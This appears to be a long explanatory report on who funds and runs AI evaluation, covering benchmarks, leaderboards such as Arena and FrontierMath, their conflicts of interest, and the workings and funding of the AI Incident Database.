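Many labs combine public and company money. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a Stanford study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, thanks the National Science Foundation and more than 20 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Accenture. The acknowledgements give no amounts, so readers can't tell whether the lab depends heavily on any one company, though having so many supporters may make that less likely. Most of these companies would welcome evidence that AI is worth the energy it uses.

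Public grants could reduce labs' dependence on companies, but they have become less certain. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Even if Congress rejects such a proposal, it can make professors reluctant to promise new students five years of funding.

### Students, timing and access

Tenure protects professors, but not the students who run many of the tests. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, according to a 2023 study in *Science* cited by Hugging Face. A student may soon apply for a job at a company whose model performed badly in the student's study. When students leave, the lab also loses their knowledge of the software.

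Applying for a grant can take many months, and by then the model that prompted the proposal may be out of date. Peer review adds more delay, which most AI researchers avoid by posting their papers online first. The HAL paper was available in October 2025, months before its 2026 conference.

University labs also rarely get access to unreleased models. Stanford's access to three closed models in 2022 depended on the developers' goodwill, and the outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have named so far are nonprofits and companies. University labs are therefore best placed to study problems that anyone can observe after release, especially those developers have little commercial reason to measure.

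### What developers neglect and outsiders cover

Bias and environmental damage are two such problems. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published with their models with 248 sources that appeared after release. They scored each for its coverage of seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
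- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

They also interviewed people at companies and nonprofits that build models.

The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers can reliably report where their data came from, what a model cost to build or how they treat content moderators. The researchers learned in interviews that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help a product win customers or a rule requires them.

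The comparison somewhat favours outsiders. The researchers searched for outside papers on each of the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, while the developers' reports covered their models in general. The 248 later sources also include 17 written entirely by developers about their own models and 20 in which developers tested their own and others' models, so only 211 were fully independent. The researchers disclose that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

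These problems don't explain why developers' own coverage has declined, or why outsiders can't supply some of the missing facts. More grants would help universities test for bias, but they wouldn't let universities find out how much electricity a company used to train a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* therefore recommends both stronger support for independent evaluators and rules that make developers disclose more.

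### Sharing results and computers

Developers, universities and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models. EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the nonprofit EleutherAI, wants them to share their results. Its project Every Eval Ever provides a standard format for results and a public collection of them. A lab that has used HELM, for instance, can convert its results to this format in one step. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results.

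In June 2026, the coalition added a way to read this collection. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a system that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It works in four steps:

1. The system collects test results, descriptions of benchmarks and basic facts about models.
2. It matches different names for the same model or benchmark.
3. It links each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind it.
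4. It flags missing settings, thin documentation, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree.

Readers see a plain-language summary by default, and researchers can switch to a view with the technical details. If a developer advertises a score of 99 percent in mathematics, a reader can check whether it covers the whole benchmark or only part of it, and whether anyone else got the same result.

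For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases, though some of those differences may be due to chance. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 percent of results.

Benchmarks also did badly. The typical one had only 10.7 percent of the recommended documentation. This figure may be too low, because the system found detailed descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks and may have missed documentation for the rest.

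There is little evidence yet on how people use the cards. The researchers interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and their feedback was generally positive. One said the time saved was "huge". The researchers have yet to test the cards systematically with users. They plan to add the cards to Hugging Face's website and are talking to the British and American government institutes. Sharing could save labs a lot of money, but someone still has to pay for the first test of each new model, and ideally for a second by an independent group.

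Public computers can help with part of that bill. In 2024, the American government began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by companies. This is most useful for open models, which a lab can download and run itself. In *DrugTargetWorld*, 300 attempts by five open models used about $44 of computing, or 15 cents each. The 240 attempts by four commercial models cost $473, or nearly $2 each. The developers of those commercial models don't release them for download, so a lab can't run them on a public computer and still has to pay the developer or ask for credits.

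## Who runs and pays for benchmarks and leaderboards

Stanford and Princeton have stopped adding models to their best-known leaderboards, but four organisations outside universities have each found a different way to keep their tests funded.

| | Who pays | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Member companies | A say in how the tests work, and the right to publish results on them |
| Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) | AI developers and other businesses, plus investors | Detailed analysis of how users voted; investors get shares |
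| Epoch AI | Mainly one donor, plus clients such as OpenAI | Public research, and benchmarks or studies made to order |
| Artificial Analysis | Businesses that use AI, and AI companies | Data, reports and private tests |

### Dues, subscriptions, sales and commissions

MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists dues of $90,000 a year for a company with 500 or more employees, and the same amount to join. Smaller companies pay $18,000 a year and $18,000 to join, and academics join free. MLCommons announced higher rates from June 2025. Members can help design the tests, publish their own results and vote. Large charities and government agencies pay as much as large companies and can take part in the work, but they can't vote on formal decisions.

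MLCommons took in $7.8 million in 2024, nearly double the year before, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*. Spending grew faster, from $2.9 million to $8.2 million, leaving a small loss. Almost all of the revenue came from "program services", a category that normally includes dues, and none came from donations.

One large company's dues are just over 1 percent of that revenue, so MLCommons can risk offending a member. Losing its main donor would hurt Epoch AI much more. But MLCommons' paying members are largely technology companies with shared interests, and people harmed by faulty AI systems don't pay dues. Non-members can at least join the group that works on AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for AI risks.

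Artificial Analysis tests hundreds of models and publishes rankings on a free website. It charges $417 a month per user for extras such as data exports and industry reports, and negotiates prices with larger organisations (Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI*). Subscriptions are the least compromised of the four sources of income, because most subscribers probably want to know which model to buy and have no reason to hope that a particular one wins.

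However, Artificial Analysis also sells private tests to AI companies, as its founders told the podcast Latent Space. Its policy bars providers from paying for results, changes in method or a place on the website. Staff also open anonymous accounts, in case a developer gives known testers a better version of its model than customers get. Artificial Analysis's early investors include Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*.

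Arena has grown far faster than the others. It started as a student project at Berkeley in 2023, became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. In June 2026, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that revenue was running at more than $100 million a year. Arena raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

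Arena's revenue rate in August was about a thousandth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined rate, which doesn't support the suggestion in The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that evaluating AI "may be nearly as lucrative as building it". Arena's customers pay for what they use, so its income could also fall quickly. Much of that income may come from helping developers improve their models, since Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training.

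OpenAI, Google and xAI use Arena's evaluations, according to its January press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. Investors who valued Arena at $3.1 billion need its sales to keep growing, and many of its most likely customers are companies it ranks. This creates the usual problem of a client paying its own evaluator. Arena has a partial safeguard because members of the public cast the votes, and it publishes its ranking software and some of its data, which lets outsiders check some of its work.

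Epoch AI depends mostly on grants from Coefficient Giving, but it also makes benchmarks and runs tests for clients. Its *Our funding* page lists three FrontierMath projects for OpenAI and one for Google DeepMind to test an AI mathematician on the same benchmark. When choosing partners, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Its first deal with OpenAI showed that ownership and secrecy can also let a client affect what readers learn.

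### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI ran a pilot of FrontierMath with money from Nat Friedman, who also backed Artificial Analysis. It then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 advanced problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needed written permission from OpenAI to show the problems to anyone else.

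In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model, which set a new record on the benchmark. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. They believed that their work would stay confidential and that only Epoch AI would use it, according to The Decoder.

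A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the arrangement to wider attention. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organization had made a mistake and should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors. The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder, but that doesn't explain why many contributors didn't know that any company was involved. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that the organization could have told them an AI company was paying.

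Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access agreements before they started work, and to publish those agreements. It also set aside a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and Epoch AI held out 20 of them, a much larger share than before. Our World in Data now states in *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

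None of this shows that o3's score was false. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and its staff said they had downloaded them only after finalizing the model's training data. But outsiders couldn't check this, and a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It might, for example, choose the version of its model that does best on those problems or collect similar practice problems, options that OpenAI's competitors didn't have.

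The holdout set offers a way to look for an unfair advantage. If an OpenAI model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the other 50, access probably helped. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error of its score (the typical size of a chance error) is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6.1 percentage points on the holdout

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 2.7 percentage points on the rest.

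The gap between the two scores then has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap reached about 13 points. The holdout could reveal a large advantage but would often miss a small one. OpenAI also has the 50 questions and could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them, though that would be much harder to excuse than looking at solutions it already owned.

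### How Arena turns votes into ranks

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair, because a model that met weak opponents would do too well. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing players who haven't all met. Each model i has a strength π, and the chance that model i beats model j is

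P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If one model has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 1, the stronger one should win three-quarters of their battles. Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into scores like chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their battles. With a 10-point lead, it should win only about 51 percent, so most users would hardly notice the difference.

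The formula can compare two models that have never faced each other if both have faced the same opponents, or if a chain of battles links them. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample and that the contest stays the same, but the share of Arena questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A model that Arena retired early was never tested on the newer mix, but its old results still affect its opponents' scores.

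In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles and found that users favoured the answer on the left. A model also did better when another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. In May, Arena added both effects to its formula so that they would no longer distort the scores, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of Arena, concerns what happened before a score became public. The study covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's model to users less often than competitors' models.

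*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, then publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and no academic lab tested any. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then released one that ranked second.

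That model differed from the one people could download. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

Developers also received unequal shares of the data from Arena's users. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. This data can help developers prepare their models for later questions, since about 7 percent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

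To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. On 500 questions taken from Arena, the copy trained without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5 percent of the time. The copy that got 70 percent of its training examples from Arena won 49.9 percent of the time, but it scored slightly lower on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, with 65.9 percent compared with 66.5. The extra data apparently made the model better at Arena's questions but not more knowledgeable.

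Arena quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than proprietary ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the questions changed, altered the final ranking.

Arena replied in *Our response* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many as Arena had room for. It also objected that the training experiment used an AI judge instead of human voters. That does limit the result, though Singh and colleagues note that rankings on those 500 questions closely match Arena's own.

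Arena also complained that the researchers had understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9 percent. Part of this dispute was about definitions. The paper gives open-weight models 29.7 percent of the data and fully open-source ones 8.9 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent. The two sides disagree much more about whether the arrangement was fair than about the numbers.

### Picking the best of 27

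Testing many versions can raise a published score even if none of them is better than the others. Imagine 27 variants with the same true score of 1,200. Each measured score is a little too high or too low, because it depends on which users happened to vote. If these errors are independent, with a standard error of 10 points, the best of the 27 will on average be about two standard errors above the truth:

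1,200 + (2 × 10) = 1,220.

The developer can publish 1,220 without having improved anything. A competitor that tests an equally good model once should expect 1,200.

Most of this advantage comes from the first few variants. Two variants add about 0.6 standard errors, ten add 1.5, 27 add 2 and 50 add only 2.25. More votes shrink it. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard error of an Arena score is roughly

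347 / √(number of votes),

which is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it publishes a score, and says it typically collects more.

Singh and colleagues ran their own simulation and gave two estimates, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and one of about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, which supports Arena's estimate. Gains can be much larger if the variants differ in quality, but then the developer has also found a model that voters prefer.

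The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the difference was within the normal margin of error, but a developer that can publish only the higher score still benefits from that chance difference.

Arena's main remedy is to collect fresh votes after a model's release. If a variant gained 20 points by luck in its first 1,200 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new ones, the excess falls to about

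20 × 1,200 / 3,200 = 7.5 points,

and it keeps shrinking. By then, however, the developer may already have advertised the higher score at launch. Fresh votes also can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to charm voters, since it will go on charming them.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the October 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

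| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers get private results and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No equal shares, but stated reasons for retiring a model |
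| Show users the models whose scores are least certain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list of all models retired from battles |

Arena fully adopted only the last one. It also made two changes of its own. A developer that gets a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the score if that proves false. These rules would have applied to a case like Llama 4.

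Arena now also labels the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. It originally planned to do this only for developers that had tested more than 10 variants at once, and promised to collect 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule applies to all developers but doesn't specify how many votes are enough, so readers can't tell how much luck still affects a score when Arena removes the label. If Arena published the number of variants tested beside each score, readers could estimate the effect.

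Developers' access to Arena's data now depends partly on whether they pay. Arena's paid service includes samples of the feedback behind its results, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Customers can use these samples to verify the results, but developers that pay may also learn more about what Arena's voters like than those that can't afford to.

### Who pays for upkeep

Every benchmark becomes less useful as its questions leak, errors turn up in its answer key and models' scores rise. Benchmarks are public goods, so no single sponsor has much reason to pay for their maintenance. A sponsor also gets most of the publicity when a benchmark is new, and correcting it later may show that the scores the sponsor advertised were wrong.

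FrontierMath needed major corrections about a year and a half after its launch. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flagged problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The changes affected 42 percent of the original 350 problems.

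If a third of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 67 percent. A score of 40 percent would then mean that the model had solved about 60 percent of the problems with correct official answers, assuming the errors were spread evenly. Corrections to the benchmark may therefore explain some of the steep rise in FrontierMath's top score during 2026.

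Secrecy probably let the errors last longer, because thousands of mathematicians who might have noticed a wrong answer never saw the problems. A benchmark with secret questions therefore needs a larger budget for checking than a public one, whose readers can report errors for free.

Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, so the company that bought the benchmark seems to have helped pay for its repair. Epoch AI lists only one donation specifically for improving FrontierMath, a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025. It can also pay for maintenance from much larger general grants, but all its other projects compete for that money.

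Organisations whose customers pay for current results can fund upkeep more easily than universities, which struggle to pay for it. Arena adds new models several times in most weeks and also repairs its scoring. Until September 2026, one of its scores for AI agents rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after a user complained, but gave no credit to a model that had avoided the mistake. Arena changed this and explained why. The income that funds this work comes from customers who need accurate scores for the newest models, but it also creates a conflict of interest.

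By September, the top score on FrontierMath was 94 percent, so only about 20 of its 338 remaining problems could still separate the best models. Epoch AI had already started a successor, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which uses problems that mathematicians have not yet solved. Nobody has the answers, so they can't leak, and a sponsor can't get them in advance. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot in December 2025. In 2026, OpenAI became a client for the project's verifier, which checks proposed solutions, and this time Epoch AI lists the arrangement publicly. Once someone publishes a solution, though, the problem is no longer a fair test for the next model, so the new benchmark will also need a steady supply of problems.

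## How the AI Incident Database works and is paid for

Like a benchmark, an incident database needs constant upkeep. Since 2020, the AI Incident Database has relied for this on a few grants, engineers employed by a research institute and, in recent years, one very active editor. In January 2026 it also began raising money from companies that sell AI compliance software.

### From a court filing to a record

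In 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained legal errors generated by AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the motion as an example several times, so readers can follow the case through the database.

Anyone can start the process by submitting a link to a news article, court document or other public source. The submitter fills in a form with the source's title, author, date and full text. Software can fetch these details from the link, but editors have to check them against the source. The submission then waits in a queue until an editor decides whether it belongs in the database. The editor has five questions to answer:

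- Did a specific event take place?
- Was an identifiable AI system involved?
- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Did the event do harm, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the main facts?

The motion meets all five criteria. It was one filing on one day, AI produced the errors, and the court and the other parties had to deal with them. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, they would count as a product error under the guide, and the database would normally exclude them.

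To judge causation, the editor considers whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause. But a leak of employee data through an ordinary access-control failure doesn't qualify just because the company collected the data for an AI project.

Next, the editor searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new source to it as another report. If not, the editor gives the event the next free incident number. Any later apology, fine or lawsuit over the motion also goes into the same record, so one mistake isn't counted as several incidents.

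Under the guide's rules and examples, the finished record would look roughly like this. The date comes from a court document, apparently from the same case, that the guide quotes as good evidence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Names the firm and the case, and states that the motion contained AI-generated legal errors |
| Date | 9 April 2026, when the firm filed the motion |
| Description | One paragraph of about 500 characters on the event, the AI's role and the harm |
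| Developer | Generative AI developers (a general label for when nobody has named the tool) |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; law firms |
| Harmed parties | The parties in this case; parties to legal proceedings; the bankruptcy court; courts |
| Systems | AI-assisted legal drafting systems; generative AI systems |
| Reports | The full text of each source, with its link, author and date |

Most of these fields pair a specific name with a general class, so a researcher can look up either one law firm or every law firm in the database. Editors may not guess a missing name. For example, the guide warns them not to infer that a law firm used a particular developer's model just because the developer is one of its clients.

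### Near misses, issues and repeated events

The database defines an incident as an event that allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system "is implicated". Most of the difficult decisions are about what counts as nearly harming someone and what counts as a single event.

The database includes a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that has started moving dangerously, or a bank employee stopping a voice-cloning scam at the last minute. It usually excludes cases where the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked as designed.

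This sensibly keeps out trivial events, but it means that successful safeguards mostly go unrecorded. An engineer can use the database to find out where protection was missing, but not which kind of emergency stop works most reliably.

Some reports describe a danger without any particular event. By late 2022, the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. None described a known case of mistaken identity, so the editors held them back. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses the case at length. One could argue that the system's existence already violated Palestinians' rights to privacy and equal treatment, but also that the checkpoints would do much the same harm without AI, in which case the reports would fail the causation test.

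Their solution was a second category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet happened or been detected. Editors now also use it for security flaws that researchers have demonstrated but no attacker has exploited. The category keeps such warnings in the database without counting them as incidents.

Repeated events are harder to handle, because a popular AI system can fail in the same way thousands of times. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions a day and one answer in 10 million led to real harm, that product alone would produce ten events a day. By comparison, the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or about 1.6 a day (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

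McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the "variant", a new event involving the same system, with similar causes and harm. Editors can file a variant under the original incident with much less work. They can also give a similar event its own number if merging the two would hide something important, such as a different victim or official response.

In practice, many similar events get their own numbers. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers additions from November 2025 to January 2026, lists five separate scams that used fake videos or other impersonations of Elon Musk. Each incident counts once regardless of severity, so a fraud that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor counts the same as an incident in which a Waymo car reportedly killed a cat. A campaign and one of its attacks can also have separate numbers. A yearly total of incidents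 therefore measures how many records the editors created, and is a poor measure of how many people AI harmed or how badly.

Some harms have no clear beginning. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because many of the children went into foster care. In such cases, the editors first try to date the event itself, then look for the earliest known harm, and use an article's publication date only as a last resort.

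### Allegations

The editors record what public sources allege or establish, and don't investigate incidents themselves. Almost every title in the November-to-January list contains a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". An editor can leave out these words once the company admits the event or a court makes a formal finding, but not after a settlement in which the company admits nothing.

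This lets the database include events that may never reach a court, but it leaves a lot of checking to the reader. A reported deepfake, for instance, may turn out to be an ordinary edited video, and the guide warns editors that detection software alone may not settle the question. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors should revise the record and may have to remove it.

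Readers also have fewer sources to check per incident than they used to. In November 2022, the database had more than 2,000 reports on more than 300 incidents, or nearly seven each. In January 2026, it had just over 5,000 reports and had reached incident number 1,361, or fewer than four each. This is probably partly because a local scam gets one article, while a disaster such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, incident number 3, gets hundreds.

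The database's staff and volunteers also debated whether a joke could count as harm after an AI-generated image of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket fooled thousands of people in 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The current guide excludes clearly labelled satire unless there is evidence of deception or harm.

### Taxonomies from outside groups

The basic record shows who was involved and what happened. Outside groups design and apply separate sets of labels, called taxonomies, that classify incidents in more detail. Two of these taxonomies cover a substantial number of incidents.

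Annotators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classify the harm, recording how serious any tangible harm was, whether it violated someone's rights or cut off access to a public service, and whether it involved a child. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur, and explains how other groups can adapt the labels to their own data.

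The other taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), classifies incidents by cause. Nikiforos Pittaras developed it with McGregor. For the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, the goal would be to draft a legal document, the method would probably be a large language model, and the failure would be invented or inaccurate legal content. Since news articles rarely explain what went wrong inside a system, annotators mark each entry as known or likely.

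Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 (at most 29 percent) had CSET labels and 188 (at most 25 percent) had GMF labels. Unless annotators have labeled many more since, the shares are now closer to 13 and 12 percent.

Low coverage can mislead people who quote the results. In its profile of the project, Mozilla called racial bias the most common source of harm, at 29 percent or more of classified incidents. But that figure covers only incidents classified by about 2023, and the mix has changed since. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews found that deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 incidents logged in 2025, or 52 percent. The older labels may still be accurate, but they are a poor guide to the database's current contents.

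CSET intended its taxonomy to show other groups what was possible, not to label every incident. Classifying every incident by hand would need its own budget, and grants are more likely to pay for a new taxonomy than for applying an existing one to more incidents. A draft policy on the database's test site, AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, would at least favour new taxonomies that somebody has already applied across the relevant incidents.

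### Why the database leaves analysis to others

McGregor began the project in late 2018, while he represented the XPRIZE Foundation at the Partnership on AI, which sponsored the work. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes two models, aviation's accident records and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw in computer security a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.

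The database copied CVE's division of labour, in which one body assigns the numbers and others do the analysis. That suited the Partnership because its members often disagreed. Technology companies funded the Partnership, but it divided its board seats between companies and nonprofits. In 2018, one of its working groups briefly considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but members could not agree whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people, so the idea failed.

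For the same reason, incidents originally had no titles. McGregor expected that companies and nonprofits would struggle to agree on them. Today the editors write the titles, because the database no longer belongs to the Partnership.

### Who runs it

The Responsible AI Collaborative, which had formed by March 2022, now owns the AI Incident Database. The database lists three voting board members: Patrick Hall and Kristian Hammond, who are professors, and Heather Frase, who runs the AI testing firm Veraitech. Hall is one of the leading contributors of incident reports and has ties to consultancies that advise on AI risk. Hall and Frase know the subject well, but their field could gain business when companies worry about AI failures.

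The code is open source under the MIT licence, so anyone can reuse it, and anyone can download the complete database. If an editor deleted or softened an embarrassing incident, someone could discover the change by comparing an old copy with the current one. Another group could also carry on from the last copy if the Collaborative closed.

Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, who also teaches English at Georgetown, would be much harder to replace. Atherton runs the submission queue and also submits most of the new incidents. The site's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902, more than half of the 1,618 incident numbers the database had reached by the end of July 2026. Anonymous contributors come next with 156, followed by Khoa Lam, a former data editor, with 93. Only Atherton and McGregor are listed as incident editors.

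One experienced editor probably applies the rules more consistently than fifty volunteers would, but the database could fall months behind if Atherton left. It is short of people who can edit. More volunteers sending in links would not solve this, since groups at CSET and the University of California, Irvine have already collected large numbers of incidents that are still waiting to be processed. The long guide that Atherton and McGregor published in October 2026 should help, because a new editor can now look up decisions that used to depend on experience.

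Automation could save some of this time. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that compares the text of a new report with existing incidents and suggests where it belongs. Matching suits software because an editor can check a suggestion in a minute but may need much longer to search more than 1,600 records. Atherton and McGregor let editors use AI for research but require them to open every source it cites. They also warn against trusting name-matching software, which may propose merging a company with its product, and the ordinary editing tools can't undo such a merge.

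The workload keeps growing. Based on the incident numbers in Atherton's roundups, the database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three after that and then 148. Editors retire duplicates, so the number of live records is probably a little below the highest incident number.

### Grants, a research institute and empty tax filings

The project's funding grew fivefold around the time the Collaborative was formed, according to the AI Incident Database's job advertisement, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022). The advertisement offered market wages, and by July 2022 the Collaborative was fully staffed, with people in California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam.

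The Waking Up Foundation gave $550,000 in 2022 to maintain the database, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant in 2023 for the same purpose. These are the two grants with public amounts, and their total of $650,000 is slightly more than the top salary METR advertises for a security engineer. Mozilla's technology fund also chose the project for its 2023 group. Kit Harris of Longview Philanthropy, which has also had links to METR, was an observer on the database's board.

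In February 2024, the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) took over development of the code, while the Collaborative kept control of the data (AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024)). DSRI is part of UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies product safety. An older version of the AI Incident Database site listed three engineers under the Collaborative who are now listed under DSRI. DSRI probably pays them. If so, their pay is probably one of the largest contributions to the project, though no public figure exists for it.

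DSRI doesn't build AI models that might appear in the database, so the conflict of interest is small. The database's dependence on Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a larger concern. McGregor helped to start DSRI and worked there in 2024, and Hammond's research centre at Northwestern University also received money from UL. If UL lost interest in AI, the database could lose most of its engineers at once.

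The Collaborative's tax filings are public but show almost nothing about its spending. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a directory entry based on the filings, lists no revenue, expenses or employees for 2023. According to a note in the filings, reproduced by Granted AI, all expenses go through the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that handles money on the project's behalf.

The arrangement is legal and common among small projects, and it can save them the cost of doing their own accounts. But the filing doesn't show what the editors earn, how much the servers cost or how long the money will last. Epoch AI lists its grants and clients on its website. The Collaborative could do the same on a single page, and it has more reason to now that it has corporate sponsors.

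### Sponsors from the compliance industry

In December 2025, traffic to the database exceeded its servers' free capacity, and hosting costs jumped. The following month, McGregor (2026) asked for donations in *Funding the AIID* and announced a one-year trial of corporate sponsorship. The sponsors are companies in governance, risk and compliance, an industry that helps businesses follow rules and avoid expensive mistakes. McGregor doubts that philanthropy is well suited to maintaining a project, though he invites donors to prove him wrong.

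The lead sponsor is Trustible, which sells software that companies use to keep track of their AI systems. Its customers can now read incident reports inside the software and get an alert when a new incident involves a product or supplier they use. For example, a hospital that has bought an AI note-taking tool could learn that the same tool had recorded a false diagnosis elsewhere.

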